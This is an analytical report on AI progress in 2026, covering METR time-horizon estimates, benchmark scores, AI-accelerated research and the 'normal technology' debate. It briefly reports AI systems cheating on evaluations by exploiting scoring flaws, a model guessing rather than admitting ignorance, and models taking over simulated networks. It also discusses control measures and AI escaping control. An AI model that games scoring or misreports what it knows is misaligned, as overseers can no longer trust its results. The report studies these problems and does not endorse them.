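METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects common misreadings of these figures. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works, and AI is usually several times faster than people when it succeeds. The AI's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, so it does not have an even chance on each one. GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always completed about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

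### The trend speeds up

METR (2026) revised its estimates in January, using 228 tasks. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because the new tasks lowered the scores of older models and raised those of newer ones. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the longest at the end of 2025, at five hours and 20 minutes, with a plausible range of about three to 12 hours.

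At the time, this looked like fast but fairly steady progress. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had written in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that horizons were growing about 50 per cent faster than in the past, without any very large jumps. He had thought an eight-hour horizon possible by then, but no model had reached it.

Forecasts soon looked too cautious. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours by early March, as Cotra acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The range around that estimate was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

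METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November, after adding much longer tasks. The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). These figures are consistent, since at that rate Opus 4.5's horizon of five hours and 20 minutes would grow to about 37 hours in the roughly ten months between the two models. Doubling every seven months, the original pace, would have produced only about 14 hours.

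### How much the time horizon can tell us

Marcus objected in *The latest AI scaling graph* that a graph can be intriguing without meaning very much. More recent critics reanalysed METR's data and found the growth rate much more reliable than the number of hours.

METR's curve treats every tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans as an equal step in difficulty. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4's horizon was about three and a half minutes, so some of the apparent progress after 2023 reflects a smaller gain in ability than the curve implies. The best models passed 30 minutes by early 2025, however, so this cannot explain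 the growth since then.

The human times are also uncertain. In January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Faisal reports that most of the times in the November tasks are estimates too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added this uncertainty to the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts made the horizons 28 to 47 per cent longer, which suggests that METR may have understated what AI can do.

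Other corrections lower the estimates. In March, METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. AI systems also sometimes cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR reviewed apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16 per cent of them illegitimate.

The most important limit of METR's measurements is that the people it times are skilled contractors who have never seen the project before. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the people who maintained METR's own software, the contractors took five to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. A task that takes a contractor 40 hours might therefore take an experienced employee only about two to eight hours. METR acknowledges this and compares its tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do.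 It also expects time horizons to vary enormously between different kinds of paid work.

METR's reply to the criticism that its tasks are too tidy is more convincing about how fast models are improving than about how capable they are. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as changing conditions or limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate. Epoch AI, using a wider set of measures, also found that progress had accelerated since 2024, when developers released models trained to reason step by step, but it warned that the acceleration might not apply to work that is hard to check.

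### Puzzles, mathematics and hacking

AI has improved even faster on some well-known exams. FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics problems. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 test whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles, and in ARC-AGI-3 the system must explore an interactive game without instructions. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported the FrontierMath scores, and ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, published or verified most of the others.

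| Test | First score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5 per cent (July 2025) | 97.6 per cent (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3 per cent (May 2025) | 95.8 per cent (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1 per cent (March 2026) | 79 per cent on the standard set-up, 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models (November 2026) |

The last row shows how much the set-up matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in September, but a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored only 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up in November. An official who quoted only OpenAI's figure would have missed this difference. The 79 per cent is the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

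In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 and one of the Millennium Prize problems. There was no known solution for a model to memorize, so the result cannot be dismissed as practice on exam questions.

The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks. In April 2026 a model took over the institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time. On 1 December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest network, unaided, in every completed run. In those runs the developers' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start. A real company with alert security staff would be harder to attack, but the eight months between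 the two results gave governments very little time to prepare.

These tests quickly become less useful. Kwa and colleagues checked their trend against SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. In February 2026, OpenAI said this test was no longer useful because models had seen some of the problems during training and many of the checks it audited rejected correct solutions. A test also stops being useful for comparing models or measuring how fast they are improving once every model scores nearly 100 per cent.

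Models that excel at one kind of problem can be ordinary or unreliable on another. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, with separate scores for mathematics and programming. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 per cent of the factual questions it could not answer correctly, instead of saying that it did not know. Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on only 4 per cent, so such frequent guessing is avoidable.

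### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI makes AI research faster, forecasts based on past progress will tend to underestimate future progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence that this is happening. According to a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. The plausible range was about 1.3 to three times, which means a year's worth of the earlier progress would take about four to nine months.

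Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, but both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. In its earlier, less independent tests of Claude Opus 5.5, METR had ten working days and five tasks, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before publication (METR, 2026).

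OpenAI estimated in November that in October its AI agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that delivers models to users. Some steps of research can therefore get much faster while people still have to do others.

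Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought METR's findings showed that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Earlier that week, Anthropic had told investors in a filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

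Cotra also calculated that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration keeps compounding. Compounding requires a loop in which better models do more research work, that work produces more progress, and that progress produces better models. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thought METR's report was strong evidence for the first step but much weaker evidence for the second, because researchers also need computing power for experiments and could run short of it. He now expected AI to take over AI research sooner than he had thought, but was less sure that progress would then keep accelerating.

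### From tests to jobs

In the November update, METR added tasks that call for judgment. One asked models to design new tests of AI that METR's researchers might want to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models mainly on problems with answers that software can check, such as programming and mathematics, so weaker results on other tasks are to be expected. A year ago METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" on the design task, but it now rates the newest ones "borderline above the bar".

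In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the longest tasks on which the companies' own staff could count on AI 80 per cent of the time. Faisal reports Naam's estimates as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

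Those ratios probably exaggerate how wrong METR's chart is. Naam got his longer figures by converting scores on Epoch's index into horizons, not from METR's measurements of the same models. Employees may also give AI tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses, whereas each task in METR's original set had been completed by at least one person. Work that takes a contractor a week can take someone who knows the project a few hours, which is close to the length of the research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete nearly half the time. The gap is still too large for "a working week" to mean a week of an employee's job.

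### Did AI approach human reasoning in 2026?

If by "reasoning" von der Leyen meant solving unfamiliar problems that have a definite answer, AI has done more than approach human reasoning, since very few people could solve the hardest FrontierMath problems and no one had proved the Riemann hypothesis in more than 160 years. The comparison is closer on ARC-AGI-3. People could solve all its puzzles when it came out, and AI went from solving almost none to solving most of them in eight months.

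If she meant the judgment to decide which problem is worth solving, or whether an argument is any good, AI was still worse than people in METR's tests. The word "approach" might just about describe the move from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it. If reasoning has to be reliable enough for an employer to give AI a skilled person's job, the prediction was wrong on Hong's evidence.

In December 2025 the prediction looked unlikely under most interpretations, so a verdict then would have been much harsher. AI had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, but only months earlier its first scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-2 had been 5 per cent or less.

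| Measure | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time horizon at 50 per cent success | About five hours | About a working week |
| Doubling time of the horizon | 131 days | About 110 days |
| Designing a test of AI that METR could use | "Clearly below the bar" | "Borderline above the bar", but none useful |
| Taking over a simulated network, unaided | Not even the institute's small one | The institute's hardest one |
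| Solving a Millennium Prize problem | No | Yes |

The two time horizons come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough. But someone who extended the seven-month trend in December 2025 would have expected less than half the horizon METR reported in November 2026. That horizon was near the top of the range Cotra thought likely in January. A critic who dismissed "next year" as hype at the end of 2025 judged the available evidence fairly but, on the problem-solving reading, was wrong about what would happen.

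The 2026 results came too late to justify what von der Leyen said in May 2025. But the companies' general claim of rapid progress held up well in those results, which makes it harder to argue that officials who expected it were simply repeating advertising. The tests give much less support to the companies' more specific claims about AI replacing skilled workers.

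## The argument that AI is a normal technology

AI has performed much better on tests than in real jobs. In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The paper argues that such a gap is usual for powerful technologies, and that governments can expect AI to keep improving quickly without expecting the economy to change quickly. If the paper is right, an official could have forecast AI's abilities correctly and still have planned for the economy to change too soon.

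### What "normal" means

When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, they mean that it is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that its effects will depend heavily on how people and institutions use it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, they added that "normal" does not mean predictable, since chatbots had already harmed some users in ways that few people foresaw.

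"AI as Normal Technology" does not deny that AI will keep improving or that it could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, but it rejects the idea that AI will leave people behind. It argues that human power comes from tools rather than biology, so AI should be compared with people who also have AI. It also argues that superintelligence, as most people describe it, is an incoherent idea.

*AI as Normal Technology* also makes the testable prediction that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. The prediction still narrowly holds. Professional forecasters were far ahead of AI systems in spring 2025, but in Metaculus' *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professionals and the ten best AI systems finished in a statistical tie.

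### Why large effects would take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. A better model directly speeds up only the first. Suppose AI can do half the tasks in an occupation, companies sell reliable products for half of those tasks, and a fifth of employers use the products. AI then does 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 5 per cent, of the work. A new model that can do every task raises this only to 10 per cent if the other two shares stay the same.

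Adoption can be extremely slow. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station opened, electricity did little for productivity. Factories gained much from it only when owners rearranged them around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Building a dependable product can also take much longer than inventing the method behind it. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced better data, which further improved the driving, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. In offices, much of the information an AI system would need is known to employees but not written down.

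Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest progress where errors do the most harm. In earlier work, they helped list about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating whether someone will commit a crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Epic, a medical software company, used a more complex model to detect sepsis. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which cannot help a doctor who has not yet noticed the infection. The example supports their point about safety but weakens their argument a little, because hospitals adopted the tool despite the fault.

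"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI benchmarks measure progress in methods much better than practical usefulness. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top tenth of candidates on the bar exam, but the exam puts more weight on knowledge of the law than on the skills lawyers use at work. Preparing a legal filing is hard to turn into a test because it takes judgment, and good lawyers can disagree about how to do it. The 2026 results from Epoch AI, in which no model met the standard expected of employees, fit this argument well.

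Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will transform the economy over decades. They call this the median outcome and give no probabilities. But a median leaves up to a 50% chance that change will come sooner, so even a government that accepts their forecast should also plan for faster change.

### Control without solving alignment

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep AI under control without solving alignment, by limiting the damage a system can do when it misbehaves. A company can give the system access only to the files it needs, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible and install an automatic shutoff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing part of human work.

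Narayanan and Kapoor are particularly doubtful about training models to refuse harmful requests. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, and a model that always refuses denies honest users a useful tool. They argue that email filters, secure browsers and trained staff are better defences, and that these would also help if an AI system started sending fraudulent emails on its own.

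Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show it to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the matter. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to calling risks speculative and then giving them low priority. The objection is fair, because astronomers could settle the question years before 2032, whereas a government may have to start preparing for dangerous AI before researchers know whether the danger is real.

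### What they want governments to do

An official who accepts this argument would stop expecting everything to change when AGI arrives. They would instead ask what the models can do, which reliable products exist, and how many hours people spend using them. The British government's 2026 scenarios already separate capability from adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis, so it is less useful to defence ministries.

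"AI as Normal Technology" recommends that governments reduce uncertainty, for example by funding research into how criminals actually use AI and by collecting reports of AI failures. It also recommends that they build resilience, which is society's ability to withstand shocks and limit the harm they cause. This includes hiring technical experts, setting up early warning systems and helping the people who defend computer networks.

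The third aim is to help AI spread, because its benefits are not automatic. Governments can train workers, publish more of their data and improve the electricity grid. Clear rules can also help, as when a US law in 2000 encouraged online commerce by making electronic signatures valid. But Narayanan and Kapoor warn against classifying whole fields, such as insurance or hiring, as high-risk, because reading a scanned insurance form is much less dangerous than deciding a claim. They also want governments to test their own AI systems properly, unlike New York City, whose chatbot told businesses to break the law.

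"AI as Normal Technology" rejects cost-benefit calculations based on the probability of an AI catastrophe, such as the £100 million example used earlier, because forecasters have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. It favours policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. This is a good way to choose between policies, but a finance minister deciding how much to spend on each still needs at least a rough range for how likely the danger is.

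### The harm of preparing for the wrong future

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, letting only a few closely watched companies build the most powerful AI would make the most likely dangers worse, though the policy may seem sensible if superintelligence is near. They worry most about people who use AI to exploit, spy on or attack others, and about companies and governments that gain too much power. Restricting AI to a few companies gives those companies more power and leaves fewer outside researchers able to study the models. It can also lead governments to neglect older problems, such as bioterrorists' access to dangerous materials. Controls on those materials protect people whether bioterrorists get their information from AI or the internet.

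The table applies their reasoning to five policies.

| Policy | If AI is normal | If superintelligence is near |
|---|---|---|
| Hire experts to test models | Helps | Helps |
| Require companies to report on safety | Helps | Helps |
| Protect hospitals and power grids from attack | Helps | Helps, but may not be enough |
| Encourage open models | Spreads power and helps defenders | May put dangerous systems beyond anyone's control |
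| License only a few developers | Concentrates power | Makes developers easier to watch |

Officials can adopt the first three without deciding who is right, but the last two require a view about the future. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously encourage open models for now and be ready to change course.

Narayanan and Kapoor may overstate how far fear of superintelligence leads to concentrated power. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it wanted to do this partly by spreading power across more companies and countries. A delay would still restrict AI much more than anything Narayanan and Kapoor support.

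### Open models under both views

Suppose a company wants to release an open model that excels at finding flaws in software. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, explains why a government might object. Nobody can contain the model once it is released, and others can retrain it to get around its safeguards. Someone who thinks such models could soon lead to uncontrollable ones has a strong reason to stop the release, because a mistaken release could not be undone. Even a few months' delay could be valuable if researchers used the time to make AI safer.

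On the normal view, hospitals and schools can use the same model to find their own security flaws before attackers do. If the government bans it, they will depend on a few suppliers, and a weakness in one popular model will affect everyone who uses it. Malicious programs similarly spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Even with a ban, attackers would soon have a similar model, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones.

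People can oppose a ban and still think AI is dangerous. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* accepts that advanced AI could help someone kill thousands or even millions of people, but argues that strict limits would not prevent this and would damage freedom.

The value of a delay depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose a ban keeps the model from attackers for four months, and defenders can repair 5 per cent of vulnerable systems each month. They will have repaired 20 per cent before the attacks begin, or 80 per cent if government funding makes repairs four times as fast. But if the ban also denies defenders the model and halves their speed, they will have repaired only 10 per cent. On these figures, the best policy is to give defenders the model first and release it to everyone later. That would be a reasonable compromise for this model, but not for one that might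 escape human control, because a few months of repairs would not make its release safe.

### The critic who accepts half the argument

Thompson (2026), a journalist, agrees that AI's effects on jobs have looked normal so far, but disagrees that its dangers have. Cars changed the world, he writes, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." He fears that AI will quickly become dangerous in new fields as it gains abilities that even its developers do not expect. He therefore supports extraordinary regulation to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

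His criticism exposes a gap in the simplest version of the normal-technology argument. Even if a bank needs ten years to reorganise itself around AI, a thief could rob it with one working program. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply published by the Knight Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that attackers do not have to wait for wide adoption. They said their argument about misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares, and had never depended on slow adoption.

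They call a policy extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. By this standard, an emergency order banning open models would be highly extraordinary. They consider voluntary testing before release much less so, and say it could give defenders time to prepare. They also consider American limits on chip exports modest, but not very effective at stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading.

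Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that governments could not control AI as they control nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known. To enforce strict limits, governments would have to restrict open models, access to closed models, and perhaps what researchers may publish. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it. It later dropped most of those restrictions, and encryption is now essential to online banking.

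Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence for resilience comes from cybersecurity. For years, free automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and defenders have benefited because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. They still expect a rough transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids at risk.

They are less convincing about whether governments will prepare in time. They admit that US policy on resilience has been underwhelming, and that resilience requires many agencies to work together, which the American government does badly. The UK AI Security Institute's tests showed how much AI can improve at hacking in eight months, and few hospital systems could replace their old software that quickly. Thompson's worry is therefore a good reason for short delays and early access for defenders, but not for a permanent ban, which attackers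 could get around.

### AI that speeds up its own adoption

In the earlier example, better AI raised AI's share of work only from 5 to 10 per cent because the number of products and users stayed the same. But AI might also build the products, learn how each firm works and train the staff. If AI could do every task, reliable products existed for 90 per cent of tasks, and 90 per cent of employers used those products, AI would do 81 per cent of the work. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that the whole debate depends on whether AI can learn to do everything people do, including managing other AI systems. It suggests the simple method of paying people to let companies record their work and then training AI on the recordings.

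Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the obstacles are outside the AI system. A more capable model cannot change the law by itself, and finding out how a new medicine affects people often still means waiting for a trial. They point out that American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although its drawbacks are well known. This reply is strong for hospitals and governments but weaker for software companies, which can test a program in seconds and need nobody's permission to change how they work.

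Some economists also doubt that it is safe to assume slow change. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement, signed by 16 Nobel laureates, warning that AI could bring a larger transformation than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. The signatories said this could happen, not that it was the most likely outcome, so their warning is compatible with a median forecast of several decades. But it is a good reason to have a plan in case change is faster.

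### Does the choice of comparison decide the answer?

People who compare AI with electricity expect its effects to take decades, because electricity's did. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too easily from the claim that effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is like earlier technologies. AI could spread gradually and still be unlike anything before it. The paper suggests that their policies may be right for the opposite reason, that AI is so unusual that it would be too risky for the West to slow its own defences.

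Narayanan and Kapoor openly assume that old patterns will continue unless there is specific evidence to the contrary. That is a reasonable starting point, but it matters what they would accept as contrary evidence. In their guide, they wrote that their view concerns AI's effects, not its abilities, so neither a disappointing model nor a sudden breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. They also described their main claim as almost tautological and "very weak". If the claim is only that laws, firms and habits slow down new technology, nearly everyone can accept it, but a government cannot use it to judge whether to expect great changes in five years or fifty.

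### What both camps accept

Kapoor and Narayanan later agreed on a clearer test with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the people behind *AI 2027*. Their joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, November 2025), defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, only faster and more cheaply. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that the normal-technology view would have failed if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within ten years.

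Both sides thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. They also agreed that AI might soon beat experts on most existing tests and yet, even at the end of 2029, sometimes fail to book a flight. For policy, they agreed on several points:

- Governments should have their own experts who can test AI and follow its progress.
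- Developers should explain their safety measures and let independent auditors check their models.
- The law should protect whistleblowers and outside safety researchers.
- Nobody should give today's AI control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Researchers should keep working on alignment, but society should not rely on it as its only defence.
- Wider use of AI in the economy is generally good.
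- Governments should watch for any company that is rapidly improving its AI in secret.

This list is useful to officials because people with such different expectations support it. But they disagree about how much protection it would provide. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect that methods that control today's AI will fail as systems become superhuman, while Kapoor and Narayanan think those methods can keep working.

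Some of the shared predictions already look too cautious. The statement's signatories, who included the people best known for predicting rapid progress, expected that AI would not be able to work alone for long periods before strong AGI, and that it would not be discovering new science independently in early 2029. AI's solutions to famous mathematical problems in 2026 count against the second prediction, at least if mathematics is a science.

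### What the authors changed in 2026

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) discussed a Google demonstration with three colleagues and acknowledged growing evidence that AI agents could work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. They criticised Google for not publishing the code or the full instructions it gave the agents. In other work that spring, they said that tests can not only overstate AI's abilities but also understate them, for example when an agent fails because a website asks it to prove it is human. Their 2025 essay had stressed only overstatement.

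They also began to take self-improving AI more seriously. In 2025 they argued that it would not lead to superintelligence, adding in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if companies achieved self-improvement. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, made this exception much more prominent, defending the normal-technology framework only "unless and until" there is a sharp break such as self-improvement. He still thought that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

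That November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organisation that will study the prospects for self-improvement and the obstacles to adoption. They now describe AI as "transformative", but still expect people and organisations to limit the speed of change more than the technology does. They have therefore kept their main economic claim, though the exception matters more now that METR has found signs that AI is speeding up AI research.

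### Which official errors the argument identifies

The argument gives little support to critics of von der Leyen's prediction that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for rapid progress in AI's abilities, so they could accept her date and still deny that the economy would change much that year.

The normal-technology argument is a better criticism of the very large computing centres in the European Commission's AI Continent plan. If few companies know how to use AI, more computing power will do little to raise productivity. The plan's measures to train workers and help businesses adopt AI are much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

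In Britain, the argument supports the Lords committee's complaint that ministers had neglected the existing regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor want many different regulators to deal with AI where people use it, and those regulators need staff who understand it. But the argument doesn't support the idea that setting up the AI Safety Institute was a mistake, because both camps want governments to be able to test models.

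The argument that AI is a normal technology does not excuse the British government for apparently failing to set up the horizon scanning it promised in 2021. People who expect AI's effects to take decades still want officials to know what the latest models can do. If firms are slow to adopt AI, a late start probably did little harm to employment policy. It did more harm in cybersecurity, where officials lost time they could have spent protecting hospitals and other public services.

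## What adoption, productivity and employment figures show

If AI were already transforming the economy, the change should appear in official statistics on how many firms use AI, how much workers produce per hour and who has a job. By late 2026 business use was growing quickly, but most of it was light, and its effects on output and jobs were small or hard to separate from those of other causes.

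### How many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share that had at between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026. The share has risen since, according to a table of the bureau's results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

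| Place | Businesses covered | End of 2025 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | All with employees | 17.7 per cent | 25.0 per cent (November 2026) |
| UK | All sizes | 25 per cent | Not available |
| UK | 10 or more staff | Not available | 35 per cent (June 2026) |
| EU | 10 or more staff | 20 per cent (2025 survey) | Not available |

The British figure for December comes from the Office for National Statistics' *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026). The June figure is higher partly because it leaves out the smallest firms, of which 28 per cent used AI. Most businesses are that small, so the share for all sizes in June was probably not much above 28 per cent. The EU figure rose from 13.5 per cent in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

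Measured AI adoption depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10 per cent said yes. It then asked about use "in any of its business functions", and the share rose to about 18 per cent. A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write job adverts could properly answer no to the first question and yes to the second. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a comparison of three American surveys for the Federal Reserve, found that the share more than doubled among manufacturers.

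Estimates of AI use depend even more on who answers the survey. At the end of 2025, 18 per cent of American firms used AI, 41 per cent of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms whose executives reported using AI. Allen thought the main reason for the gap was that large firms use AI most and employ most people. Firms with at least 250 staff make up 0.9 per cent of American firms but have 56 per cent of the employees. However, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the Census Bureau's own data, found that weighting firms by number of employees raises the 18 per cent figure only to 32 per cent, so most of the remaining gap to 78 per cent must have other causes. Executives may know about uses that the person filling in a government form does not, or feel pressure to say that their company uses AI.

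Another estimate comes from the payment records of one company, Ramp, where 55.9 per cent of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) reported this as more than half of businesses, but *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that the figure covers only businesses in Ramp's data. Ramp's customers may well be keener on new software than the average firm.

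These differences make international comparisons risky. Britain led the United States by 25 per cent to 18 in the official business surveys at the end of 2025. But the United States led by 43 per cent to 36 in surveys of workers in early 2026, according to the British statistics office, the ONS.

Comparisons over time are safer if the survey question stays the same. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census data that appeared to show large companies giving up on AI. Willison (2026) updated the chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* and found that, despite the apparent decline in 2025, AI use at companies with at least 250 staff rose from about 30 per cent in February 2026 to about 40 per cent in October. The survey used the same broader question throughout those months.

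### How much they use it

A firm counts as an AI user whether it has rebuilt its business around AI or has one employee who summarises emails with it. Only 10 per cent of the British firms that used AI in June 2026 said they used it extensively. The average firm using AI had 1.6 types of AI technology, up only slightly from 1.4 in late 2023. In the United States, 57 per cent of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, and 12 per cent of workers used generative AI daily in November 2025.

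Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds regularly used AI themselves, but their use averaged only an hour and a half a week.

Suppose 40 per cent of workers used AI for an hour and a half of a 40-hour week, and it doubled their speed while they used it. Each of them would produce nearly 4 per cent more, and output across the economy would rise by 1.5 per cent. Spread over three years, that is half a percentage point a year. So AI could be extremely useful while people are using it and still be hard to detect in national statistics.

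### The programmers who were slower with AI

METR's 2025 trial of programmers became the best-known evidence that AI's benefits were exaggerated. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, though they believed afterwards that it had made them 20 per cent faster.

Random assignment makes this much better evidence than a survey. But the study covered only 16 developers, who used the tools available from February to June 2025. They were experts working on real projects, where an assistant is less useful than it would be to a newcomer.

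METR started a larger experiment that August with newer tools. METR (2026) called the results unreliable, mainly because many more developers now refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Developers who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would tend to understate the benefit. METR thought AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but described its data as "only very weak evidence" of how much more (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

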